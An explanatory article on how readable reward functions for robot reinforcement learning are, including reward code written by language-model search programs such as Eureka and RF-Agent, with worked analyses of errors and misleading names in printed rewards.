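# Interpretability of automatically designed reward functions in robot control

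## What are a reward function and a policy, and what counts as understanding them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Roboticists use it to produce controllers for movements that are hard to program directly, such as walking over rough ground or turning an object between the fingers. The reward function, the rule that assigns the reward, is often a few dozen lines of code. Engineers long wrote this code themselves, but more recently large language models have been writing it too, as part of automated procedures that try many versions and keep the ones that work best. The interpretability of these reward functions concerns what a person can learn by studying them, about both the reward and the trained robot.

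### A hand that turns a block

In one task that illustrates these terms, a robot hand holds a small block on its palm and has to turn it to a target orientation without dropping it. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a controller for this task using the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

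In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes the general problem as a loop over discrete time steps. At each step the learner receives a representation of the current state and executes an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single real number, and enters a new state. In the block task the state consists of 60 numbers, which give the angles and velocities of the hand's joints and the position, rotation and velocities of the block. An action consists of 20 numbers, each a desired joint angle relative to the current one, and the hand receives a new action about twelve times a second.

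The policy is the learned controller. Formally, it maps a state to a probability distribution over actions. Here it is a neural network with memory that receives only part of the state, as 22 numbers that give the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation the block still needs to reach its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues left out several of the hand's sensors because their noise would have been hard to simulate.

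The reward function for this task is short. Let dₜ be the angle, in radians, between the block's orientation and the target at step t. The reward for the step is

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

with 5 points added whenever the block comes within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, at which moment a new target appears, and 20 points subtracted for a drop. Successive differences cancel when summed, so turning the block one radian towards the target earns one point in total, and turning it away and back again earns nothing. A drop costs as much as the bonuses for four reached targets.

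Training does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the expected value of the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and steps of 80 milliseconds, a point earned ten seconds from now is worth a little over a quarter as much as one earned now. The learning algorithm runs the current policy for many episodes, estimates which actions led to a higher return than the policy's average from the same state, adjusts the network to make those actions more probable, and repeats the process. It uses only the numbers that the reward function outputs, so none of the reward code ends up in the network.

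### Reward function and fitness function

The simplest reward for the block task, 1 when the block reaches its target and 0 at every other moment, would be a poor one to learn from. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, explain that when a task reward is sparse, or arrives only after many steps, estimates of it become noisy and carry little learning signal. In the block task, few orientations would earn the reward. The share of all possible orientations within an angle θ of a given target is (θ − sin θ)/π, or about one in 300 for a tolerance of 0.4 radians and about one in 19,000 for 0.1. An untrained policy moves the fingers more or less at random and will often drop the block before reaching any of these orientations. If every episode scores zero, the algorithm has no basis for preferring one movement to another.

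Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which introduced a widely used robot simulator, prints shaped reward code for the same Shadow hand. At each step the code computes

r = −10·D + 1/(θ + 0.1) − 0.0002·A

where D is the distance between the block and its target position, θ is the angle left to turn, and A is the sum of the squared actions, a measure of how violently the hand moves. Each added part is a reward term. The orientation term is worth about 0.3 points a step when the block faces the opposite way, 2 points at 0.4 radians and 10 points at a perfect match, so that almost any small turn changes the score. Reaching the target brings a further 250 points. The code also has a penalty for letting the block fall, with its value listed as zero.

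Shaping terms can pull the policy away from the task. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that is supposed to walk fast. A term that favours a human-like gait may keep it from finding a faster, less human one. Sometimes the result is reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. One family of shaping terms is harmless in theory. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) note in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, where Φ is a function of the state, and s and s′ are the states before and after the step. (The OpenAI term dₜ − dₜ₊₁ has this form if Φ is minus the angle and γ is 1.) The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, though, and Lee and colleagues point out that methods built on it often do worse in practice than simply maximising the shaped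 reward.

Once a reward contains shaping terms, its total no longer measures whether the robot did the task, so someone must supply a separate measure. Work on automated reward design calls this the fitness function. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a program that searches for reward code, defines it formally. A reward function R scores single steps, while a fitness function F scores a whole policy. The aim is to find the R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains on R. For the Shadow hand, F is the number of target orientations reached in a row, each to within 0.1 radians. *DeXtreme* (2022), which set an anthropomorphic hand the same task, also counted consecutive targets, but with a tolerance of 0.4 radians, which about sixty times as many orientations satisfy.

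The reward function and the fitness function differ more in role than in form. A designer can use the fitness function, which tests for success, as the reward, and Ma and colleagues do this for comparison. A reward search is an automated procedure that trains a policy on each of many candidate rewards. During training, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy using only the reward. The search then uses the fitness function to rank the candidates. Both functions are formulas that a person or program wrote to try to capture the designer's intent, which is distinct from either formula.

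### Training in simulation

Teams that train robot hands by reinforcement learning do so mostly in simulation, according to Pei's (2026) survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain that they do this because the algorithms need millions of samples and physical trials are slow and costly. Their setup of 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. A simulator only approximates the physics of a real hand, so they randomly varied friction, masses, delays and much else between episodes so that the policy would tolerate the differences. Running a simulation-trained policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. Later work on the same task, such as *From Simple to Complex Skills* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2025), also uses it.

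The reward function is normally not deployed with the robot. The simulator provides the block's exact pose, which makes the reward easy to compute. On OpenAI's physical hand, cameras and a motion-capture system supplied the policy with its observations, and nothing in the control loop computed a reward. A team that continues training on the real robot does need a reward there, but this is less common. Reward code therefore cannot stop or correct a deployed robot. The 20-point penalty for a drop influenced the policy during training, but the deployed hand contains no rule against dropping things. Anything a person infers about the robot from its reward code depends on the training process and the simulator, and either can make the inference wrong.

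### Four things a person might want to know

Michaud and colleagues argue for studying the reward instead of the policy because goals are often simpler than the means of reaching them. They borrow the example of a passenger whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. Whether someone who understands reward code can make a similar prediction depends on what "understanding" means. The word covers at least four abilities: reading what each line computes, predicting which behaviour the reward scores highest, predicting what a policy trained on it will do, and spotting an error before deployment.

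Reading the code is the least demanding of these. In the *Isaac Gym* code, the comment above one line reads "distance from the hand to the object", but the line computes the distance from the object to its target position. A reader who knows some programming and a little geometry can see that the comment is wrong without knowing how robots learn.

Predicting the highest-scoring behaviour is harder, because terms compete with one another and add up over time. Suppose the tolerance in the same code is 0.1 radians. A hand that holds the block just outside the tolerance collects nearly 5 points a step for as long as it stays there. If it reaches the target instead, it gets 250 points and a new target, for which the orientation term will usually start below 1 point a step. Ignoring discounting, a hand that needs 25 steps per target earns at least 10 points a step from the bonuses, so it scores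 more by reaching targets than by hovering. A hand that needs 100 steps earns 2.5 points a step from the bonuses and roughly 1 more along the way, so it would score more by hovering. The best behaviour therefore depends on how fast the hand can turn a block, which the code does not specify. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, note more generally that people may understand every feature of a reward and its weight and still be unable to work out an optimal plan. They propose testing this by asking people to demonstrate the behaviour they think best, then dividing the reward it earns by the highest reward attainable.

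Understanding a reward function is not enough to predict what a trained policy will do, since training can stop short of the best behaviour and one reward permits many policies. *Visual Dexterity* (2022) describes a controller for turning objects of many shapes. When the success criterion, which also served as a reward signal, checked only whether the orientation was close to the target, the controller tended to make the object oscillate around the target. The designers then extended the criterion to penalise movement of the fingers and the object. The original criterion was easy to read, but to foresee the oscillation, a reader would have had to notice that it did not require stillness and then guess that training would not produce stillness anyway.

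To spot an error in a reward function, a reader needs some idea of what the designer wanted, which the code does not contain. The *Isaac Gym* paper prints one reward both as code and as a mathematical formula, and the formula has an error. It gives the angle left to turn as 2·arcsin(max(1, n)), where n is a length that never exceeds 1. The code correctly caps n at 1, so the formula should use "min" instead of "max". As printed, the formula gives half a full turn for every orientation of the block. The orientation term would then be constant, the hand would never earn the bonus, and training would give it no incentive to turn the block. A reader who catches the error avoids a wasted training run and the difficulty of diagnosing it afterwards. Michaud and colleagues observe that when rollouts (recorded runs of the trained policy) go wrong, it is often unclear whether the reward was bad or the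 training failed.

### Written by hand, found by search, stored in a network

When reward code is written by hand, there is at least an author to ask, though the author may not be able to explain much. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered the results sub-optimal. A weight of −0.0002 may just be the last value somebody tried. Some designers do simplify their rewards with readers in mind. *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023) replaced a reward containing an inverse-angle term with one that is linear in physical quantities, partly because the total for an episode is then easier to interpret.

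Reward code found by search looks much like hand-written code. An example that Ma and colleagues print for an object-turning task has a rotation reward, a distance reward and an angular velocity penalty, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and comments above some of the terms. A language model, not a person, proposed the terms and constants, and the search keeps a candidate of this kind because policies trained on it score well on the fitness function. Ma and colleagues call such code "white-box", in contrast to the black-box rewards that other methods learn from demonstrations. The label is fair as far as reading the code goes, but it does not establish the other three abilities, for which searched code may be better or worse than an engineer's.

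A reward can also be stored in the weights of a neural network. Researchers use this approach when the goal is too complicated to write down, and they train the network on human demonstrations or on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. *Isaac Gym* includes a related case called AMP, which teaches a simulated humanoid to move like a person in a set of motion recordings. A network estimates the probability D that a motion came from the recordings rather than the policy, and the reward is −log(1 − D), which is about 0.7 when D is 50% and 2.3 when D is 90%. The formula is short but reveals almost nothing about which movements score well, because that information is spread across the network's weights. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) consider it important to check learned rewards before deployment, partly because they may fail to represent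 what users prefer. The boundary between learned rewards and reward code is not sharp, because a program can call a network to compute one of its terms. Such a program is readable except for the network's part.

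## How does a program search for a reward function?

Reward searches differ mainly in how they generate candidates and how they choose among them. The early searches generated candidates by random variation. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, by Niekum, Barto and Spector, described one in 2010. Genetic programming maintains a population of small programs, alters them at random, exchanges parts between them and drops those that score worst. Chiang and colleagues and Faust and colleagues published further evolutionary searches in 2019. Ma and colleagues say that all three searched only over the parameters of human-supplied templates. This seems inconsistent with the 2010 title, since genetic programming normally changes a program's structure as well as its constants.

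Language models let programs start from a sentence describing the task. In *Language to Rewards* (2023), Yu and colleagues used one language model to fill in a template describing the desired motion, and a second to turn that description into calls to a fixed set of reward terms prewritten by people. Ma and colleagues reimplemented this method for comparison and printed a reward it produced for a humanoid that should run as fast as possible. Its three lines set a torso height of 1.1, a torso velocity of 3.6 and an angle to the target of 0. The flaw is easy to see because the second line penalises any departure from 3.6, including running faster. The policy trained on this reward did no better than one trained directly on the fitness function.

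### Eureka, step by step

Eureka, a program that Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, had the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward function without a template. For the Shadow hand, the model received a one-sentence description of the task (to make the hand spin the object to a target orientation) and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracted the passages that define the robot's state and actions, which contain the names of the variables a reward may use, and omitted any existing reward code. The prompt also required the function to return each reward term separately as well as the total, and to give a separate name to the constant that sets the steepness of any exponential applied to a term.

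The model then wrote 16 candidates independently. Some did not run because of programming errors, but independent sampling makes it unlikely that all of them fail. If each candidate has a 70% chance of failing, all 16 fail about 0.3% of the time. In every task that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 candidates ran. Eureka trained a policy on each working candidate, with the same learning algorithm and settings, and scored the policy with the fitness function. It then selected the candidate whose policy scored highest in that round.

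A score alone does not show why a reward worked or failed. Eureka therefore compiled a text summary, which Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection. The summary listed the values of every reward term and the fitness function at intervals during training, and it came with advice on interpreting them. If the success rate had stayed near zero, the model was to rewrite the entire function. If a term had hardly changed, the learning algorithm had been unable to improve it, and the model was to rescale, rewrite or discard it. If one term was much larger than the others, the model was to scale it down.

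The winning code, its summary and the advice formed the prompt for 16 new candidates. Ma and colleagues illustrate the resulting edits with a reward for turning an object. As printed, the first version adds the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward increases as the fingers move away. A revised version uses exp(−10·d) instead, which falls from 1 at zero distance to 0.37 at ten centimetres. Other edits raised the steepness of the rotation term from 20 to 30 and added a penalty for angular velocity. After five rounds, the search returned the best reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the procedure five times for each task because separate runs can end at different rewards.

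### Results and ablations

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator, and the other 20 required a pair of Shadow hands to perform actions such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the tasks' designers. Their main claim is that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. However, the benchmark's developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

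Eureka also helped train a simulated Shadow hand in a new skill, spinning a pen through many turns in a row. The policy was trained in two stages with the same reward from Eureka's search, first to turn the pen to random orientations and then to follow the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the spin from the start could not complete a single turn.

To find out what the summary contributed, Ma and colleagues reduced it to the fitness values alone. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with much larger losses on the more complex robots. This gives some support to the view that searched rewards are transparent, because separate, named terms help the search as well as a human reader, so designers have a practical reason to insist on them. Repeated revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 candidates gave better rewards than one round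 of 32. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rewards, performance dropped but still matched or exceeded that of the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks. When the search started from a human reward, it improved on both that reward and its own unaided result in every task tested. Most of the rewards it found without such a start correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively.

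In another experiment, a person's written comments replaced the automatic summary. The task was to make a humanoid run, and the comments described the behaviour the person wanted and the corrections needed. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people uninvolved in the work a video of the resulting robot beside one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments, which ran a little slower but with a steadier gait. Human oversight here relied on watching the robot, and neither the comments nor the vote required anyone to understand the reward code.

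### Reading 400 candidates

Eureka generates 16 candidate reward functions in each of five rounds and repeats the search five times, which makes 400 candidates per task and 11,600 for the benchmark's 29 tasks. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later search with 80 candidates per task, the language model produced between 24,000 and 83,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is 300 to 1,000 tokens per candidate, or about a page of code. At five minutes a page, a reviewer would need about 33 hours to read the candidates for one Eureka task and 970 hours for all 29.

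A reviewer would not have to read everything, though, because the final reward in a run descends from at most one winner per round. Its history consists of at most five programs and the four summaries between them. From these documents, the reviewer could learn when each term entered the reward and how the earlier versions had trained, but not whether a given term does anything useful. The search compares whole reward functions, so a term can survive simply because it arrived in the same candidate as a better one. To find out whether the term is useful, someone would have to delete it and train again.

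### Searching a tree

Eureka builds each round on the winner of the round before and forgets the rest. Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *RF-Agent* (2026) that this greedy strategy tends to converge too early on a mediocre design, and that a low-scoring reward may still be a few edits away from a good one. Their program, RF-Agent, keeps every candidate in a tree, in which each reward function hangs below the one it modifies. It chooses where to work next by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that weighs the promise of a branch against how little the search has explored it. Starting at the top, the program moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

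q + λ·(√(2·ln(N + 1)/n) + v)

until it reaches a candidate with no descendants. Here q is the candidate's fitness, adjusted for the scores of its best descendants and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child. The last part, v, comes from the language model, which considers how an expert would do the task and then estimates how likely the reward is to produce a policy of that standard. Gao and colleagues added v because on hard tasks nearly all early candidates have a fitness of zero, which leaves nothing else to distinguish them.

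The weight λ shrinks as the search proceeds. Suppose one child has a q of 0.9 after nine visits and another has a q of 0.5 after one visit. Ignoring v, their totals are 1.63 and 2.69 when λ is 1, so the program explores the second child. When λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.97 and 0.72, so it returns to the first.

The language model writes new rewards starting from the chosen candidate, using five kinds of instruction. It can be asked to change the reward's structure, change only its constants, borrow terms from high-scoring candidates elsewhere in the tree, reason from the sequence of edits that led to the chosen candidate, or write something unlike the existing candidates. The program trains a policy on each new reward and passes the scores back up the tree.

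Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks from the same two collections that Eureka used. On seven Isaac Gym tasks, with GPT-4o writing 80 candidates per search, RF-Agent's average normalised score was 2.68 against 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, 0 is the result of training on the fitness function and 1 is the result of the human reward. Most of RF-Agent's average comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human reward succeeded in only 11% of attempts and RF-Agent's 79% therefore scores above 10. Without the cabinet, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. The gap is wider with the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, at about 1.25 against 0.83, which suggests that a more careful search matters most when the language model is weak. For the ten two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues raised the limit to 512 candidates per search, and RF-Agent clearly outperformed Eureka on most of them.

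### From cheap tests to costly ones

Training uses almost all of the resources in a reward search. Chang and colleagues report that the language model cost less than one yuan per task, while training took 46 minutes to 12 hours on four graphics processors. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that postpones this training by first testing candidate reward functions on easier measures. The task is to steer a wheeled robot to a goal through a crowd of up to 20 simulated people.

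The first measure requires no training. Zhao and colleagues recorded ten runs of a robot in each of 100 scenes. A fixed rule ranks the ten runs, placing success above progress and progress above collision. Each candidate reward also ranks them by the total reward each run would have earned. The candidate's score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. This comparison can catch problems like one in the reward from which the search starts. Zhao and colleagues describe that reward's shaping term as reflecting distance to the goal, but the printed code rewards distance from the starting point, in any direction. A robot that wandered the wrong way would earn reward under this term, but the fixed rule would rank its run low.

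Eight candidates go through ten generations of this test, with the language model altering and combining them. The program then trains a small policy on each candidate for 8,000 steps in each of 16 rounds, and a full policy for ten million steps in each of three more. After each round of training, the language model edits the candidates' code based on measures such as success rate and time taken. The 128 short trainings together use about a tenth as many steps as one full training. Zhao and colleagues write that only a small subset of candidates reaches full training, but their pseudocode puts all eight through all three rounds, for a total of 24 full trainings. Even so, a search cost them $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD, another reward search that uses a language model.

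Policies trained on EvoNav's reward reached the goal in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 91.4% for CARD's reward, 89.4% for the hand-designed reward and 86.7% for Eureka's, all with the same type of network. However, a comparison of language models in the same paper lists the hand-designed reward at 84.3%, with no explanation for the difference. That 5.1-point difference is larger than EvoNav's 3.8-point lead over the hand-designed reward. Robots trained on EvoNav's reward also collided less often than those trained on the hand-designed one, but spent 84% more of their time in places that people were about to occupy.

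The method depends on quick tests ranking candidates in roughly the order that full training would. Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that performance is distributed similarly across the stages, especially the last two, but individual candidates could still change rank. Stronger evidence is that rewards taken after the short trainings, with no full-scale refinement, already led to a success rate of 92.9%.

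### Divided roles and a shared pool

In Eureka, a bad round can set back later rounds, because the next prompt contains the best candidate of that round even if an earlier one was better. Chang and colleagues' search, R2E, keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far. A new candidate replaces the worst in the pool if its policy performs better. When the pool held 16 rewards instead of five, the search drew more often on mediocre ones, and the speed of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, fell from 7.3 to 3.8.

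R2E also gives the language model three different sets of instructions. As Explorer, the model receives the best reward and another from the pool and must depart from both. As Guardian, it receives only the best and makes cautious repairs, such as limiting extreme values and rebalancing weights. As Evolver, it combines two rewards from the pool and makes a few small changes. The first round has no roles. After that, the Explorer's share of the 16 candidates falls from 12 to 8, 4 and finally 0, while the other two roles divide the rest. The roles behaved much as intended on one task involving hand manipulation, where the Explorer's candidates had an average score of 4.9 and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and varied little.

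Chang and colleagues compared R2E with its predecessors on 14 tasks, giving each search 80 candidates and the same language model, Qwen3-Max. On the six Isaac Gym tasks, the average normalised scores were 2.49 for R2E, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. The cabinet task again inflates these averages, which are about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13 without it. R2E also had the highest average success rate on the eight two-handed tasks. As with RF-Agent, a stronger language model can shrink R2E's advantage. R2E's reward let the Shadow hand reach four more targets in a row than Eureka's did with Qwen3-Max, but 1.7 more with GPT-5.4.

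Larger searches did even better. On a task where two hands pull the cap off a pen, generating 24 candidate reward functions per round instead of four raised the success rate from 60% to 95%. A team that cares only about performance therefore has good reason to generate more code than anyone will read.

### Readability in the prompts and in the selection

Some of these searches do address readability, through their instructions to the language model. EvoNav's first prompt calls for well-commented code with clear variable names "to facilitate human understanding". In R2E, the Guardian is told to prioritise clarity and simplicity, and the Explorer and Evolver must tie every term to a clear behaviour. RF-Agent has the model state its design idea in a sentence before writing the code. The code may depart from that idea, particularly while the model corrects errors, so the model writes a new description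 once the code runs. Gao and colleagues introduced this step to give later prompts accurate information, but a human reviewer could also use the descriptions.

Eureka chooses which candidates survive by fitness alone, as does R2E when it admits rewards to its pool. EvoNav first uses the agreement between rankings, then measures of navigation. RF-Agent's formula combines fitness, visit counts and the model's prediction of how good the policy will be. None of these rules favours the simpler of two rewards that perform equally well, or penalises a misleading name.

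Chang and colleagues print an example of the result for a task in which two hands lift a pot by its handles. Over the search, the reward grows from three terms to six. The sixth is an "efficiency bonus", described in a comment as discouraging unnecessary hand movement after the grasp. However, its "hand_movement" variable holds the distance between the hands and the handles, which the grasp term already uses. The Evolver built this version from two other rewards. In one of them, a comment noted that hand velocities were not available and that the term was a substitute, but the Evolver kept the term without that comment.

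## Why can short, commented reward code mislead its reader?

The papers on Text2Reward and Eureka, two well-known reward generators, present generated code as something people can understand. *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls reward code interpretable and says that reward models stored in neural networks are not. Text2Reward gives a language model a description of the robot and its surroundings as Python classes, along with an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position". The model returns code that works with named quantities, such as the distance from the gripper to the chair. The simulator supplies these quantities directly, so the code does no image processing.

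In this example, a user also asks the robot to keep the chair standing, so the code applies a 5-point penalty whenever the chair tilts more than 0.2π radians (36 degrees). Anyone who finds 36 degrees too lenient can change the number, whereas a neural network has no single weight that a person could adjust to the same effect.

Ma and colleagues support their "white-box" label by comparing two rewards for a task in which a pair of hands pushes two blocks to separate goals. The human-written reward takes about 40 inputs and contains several disabled lines from earlier attempts. One of its variables, "up_rew", measures how far the blocks are from their goals rather than their height. Eureka's reward has five inputs and four terms, with comments that explain them. Ma and colleagues describe it as "clean and interpretable" and easy to inspect and edit.

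Reading the code did help once in their experiment with a running humanoid, where a person's comments guided the search. The first three comments described the robot's gait, but the fourth pointed out that the newest reward had lost an earlier penalty for a low torso. Most corrections in this line of work come from watching the robot, though. Xie and colleagues showed the person giving feedback a video and a learning curve but none of the code, and they count it as an advantage that users don't need to know how to program. They also ran each program and returned any error messages to the language model, which cut the rate of faulty code from 10% to almost zero. This check doesn't catch code that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing.

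Eureka's block-pushing reward is easy to read, but it appears to describe the wrong task. The task has two blocks, and the human-written code measures each block's distance to its own goal. Eureka's code instead uses a single object position and rewards its closeness to both goals. If the goals are 40 centimetres apart, the two terms sum to 0.455 when the object is at either goal and 0.452 when it is halfway between them. The comments describe the code correctly ("pushing the block to the left goal", then to the right one), so a reader would have to compare the code with the task to notice the missing block.

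### One orientation with two rewards

Ma and colleagues print two further rewards that outperformed the human reward while correlating negatively with it. One is for the Shadow hand and has a normalised score of 1.45. Zero on this scale is the fitness function's result, not zero targets, so the hand did not necessarily reach 1.45 times as many targets as with the human reward.

The rotation term compares the block's orientation with the target's, each written as a quaternion, which is four numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a turn by an angle α about some axis, one of the numbers is cos(α/2) and the other three are the axis's unit vector multiplied by sin(α/2). Adding a full turn to α reverses the sign of all four numbers but leaves the block's orientation unchanged, so a quaternion q and its negative −q represent the same orientation. The dot product d of the two quaternions is found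 by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. It is 1 or −1 when the block matches the target and 0 when the block is half a turn away. The angle left to turn is 2·arccos(|d|).

The code stores d in a variable named "q_dist", for quaternion distance, although d is largest when the two quaternions are equal. It then computes

m = min(d, 1 − d)

and sets the rotation reward to exp(−0.5·m). According to the comment, the first step makes sure that the distance lies between 0 and 1. In fact m ranges from −1 to 0.5. A formula that would fit the comment is 1 − |d|, which is the same as min(1 − d, 1 + d).

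| Dot product d | Angle left to turn | m as printed | Rotation reward as printed | Rotation reward using 1 − abs(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| −0.5 | 120° | −0.5 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| −1 | 0° | −1 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

As printed, the term gives a block exactly at the target orientation either 1.00 or 1.65, depending on a sign that has no physical meaning. It also gives 1.00 to a block half a turn away from the target.

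A policy can still learn the task from this function, because the reward peaks only at d = 1 and d = −1, and both are the target orientation. If the quaternion changes smoothly as the block turns, a policy that keeps moving towards higher reward will end up at the target, but it may turn the block further than necessary. At d = 0.3, for example, the target is 145 degrees away, but the reward rises in the other direction, which requires a turn of 215 degrees. If both signs of d are equally likely, about 30% of random starting orientations have this problem.

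The printed function contains no bonus for reaching a target. When d is near −1, a hand that stops just short of the target keeps earning about 1.65 a step from the rotation term, whereas the term starts at 1.06 on average for a new random target. Unless the simulator adds its own bonus, the rotation term therefore favours stopping short. The trained hand did reach more targets than one trained on the human reward, so either the simulator supplied a bonus or training did not settle on stopping short, but a reader cannot tell which from the function alone.

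Another Shadow hand reward from the same search also mishandles the sign, but in a different way. It uses exp(−10·(1 − d)), which is 1 when d is 1 and about two billionths when d is −1, so the same correctly turned block can earn the full reward or practically nothing. A policy trained on this reward still reached about nine targets in a row.

### Fingertips that earn more at a distance

The first of these Shadow hand rewards multiplies the rotation reward by a closeness term and subtracts a penalty. To calculate the closeness term, the code computes exp(−10·x·c) for each fingertip and averages over the five fingertips. Here x is the fingertip's distance from the centre of the block, and c is 1 if x is less than 10 centimetres and 0 otherwise.

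A fingertip at 5 centimetres contributes 0.61, and one just inside 10 centimetres contributes 0.37. At 11 centimetres, c becomes 0, so the exponent is also 0 and the contribution is 1.00, as if the fingertip were at the centre of the block. The multiplier c is a mask, a factor of 0 or 1 that switches part of a formula on or off. The language model that wrote the code probably included the mask to switch off the reward for distant fingertips, but putting it inside the exponential gives them the maximum reward, since exp(0) is 1.

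The penalty partly compensates. The code subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is 10 centimetres or more from the block, however many there are. With R for the rotation reward, five fingertips at 5 centimetres earn 0.61·R, and five distant ones earn R − 0.5. Moving all five away is worth more when

R − 0.5 > 0.61·R

which happens when R exceeds about 1.27. The table shows that R reaches this level only for negative d, within about 123 degrees of the target. Fingertips at 3 centimetres would never gain by leaving, because R would have to exceed 1.93 and its maximum is 1.65. Once a single fingertip has left, however, the hand has already incurred the whole penalty, and every other fingertip adds to the reward by leaving too.

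This arrangement also means that a dropped block can score higher than a held one. A block that has fallen far from the hand scores R − 0.5, while a block held with all fingertips at 8 centimetres scores 0.45·R, so the dropped block scores higher whenever R is above 0.91. The comment over the penalty accurately describes it as applying "if the agent is not close enough to the object", but a reader has to put numbers into all three parts at once to learn that being far away can still score higher than being moderately close.

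Reward code has the advantage that a reader can easily put numbers into it. Everything in the last two subsections follows from a few lines of arithmetic, with no training run or robot. A reader can also evaluate a neural reward at chosen points, but has no short formula for working out where the peaks are or when one term outweighs another.

### A drawer worth hundreds of points

The second reward trains a robot arm to open a cabinet drawer. Its normalised score of 11.98 is inflated by the weak human reward for this task. The code sums three terms. The grasp distance reward is 1/(1 + 20·g), where g is the distance from the gripper to the handle in metres. The handle grasping reward is exp(−20·f), where f is the sum of the two fingers' distances to the handle. The drawer opening reward is exp(20·x), where x is how far the drawer is open.

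The three terms look equally important because their formulas all use the constant 20 and the code gives them no separate weights. But a minus sign in front of the 20 keeps the second term below 1, while a plus sign lets the third grow very large. The first two terms together can never exceed 2. The third is 1 when the drawer is closed, 7.4 at 10 centimetres, 55 at 20, about 400 at 30, and about 2,400 at 39, where the fitness function counts the drawer as open.

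The balance between the terms therefore changes during the task. While the drawer is shut, the third term is constant, and the robot can earn more only by bringing its gripper to the handle. Once the drawer has moved about 5.5 centimetres, the third term has grown by more than the other two could ever provide. At 30 centimetres, another millimetre adds about 8 points, four times the maximum for a perfect grip. This may be a good way to teach the task, since the robot gets help with the first step and then a strong incentive to finish. But after the first few centimetres the reward provides almost no incentive to keep a proper grip on the handle, although a reader who relied on the names might expect the trained robot to do so throughout.

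The best behaviour again depends on when the simulator ends an episode. If the episode continued after the drawer had opened fully, the robot would do best to open it and hold it there. If the episode ended as soon as the drawer passed 39 centimetres, the robot could earn more by holding the drawer at 38 centimetres and collecting about 2,000 points a step.

### What the negative correlations show

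Two reward programs can look different and still compute the same thing, so Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka's rewards were new in substance by comparing them with the human rewards. They took every transition (a step from one state to the next) from a training run on a Eureka reward, calculated both rewards for each, and found the Pearson correlation. This is 1 if one reward rises linearly with the other, −1 if it falls linearly, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The correlation was −0.26 for the Shadow hand and −0.30 for the cabinet.

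The Eureka paper found lower correlations between its generated rewards and human-written ones on harder tasks. It explains this by suggesting that human rewards are less likely to be close to optimal on those tasks, which leaves more room for rewards that are different and better. From the negative correlations, it concludes that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition.

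A negative correlation means only that, across the transitions in that run, the Eureka reward tended to be lower when the human reward was higher. The tendency was weak. A straight-line fit between the two rewards would account for 9% of the variation at a correlation of −0.30 and 7% at −0.26.

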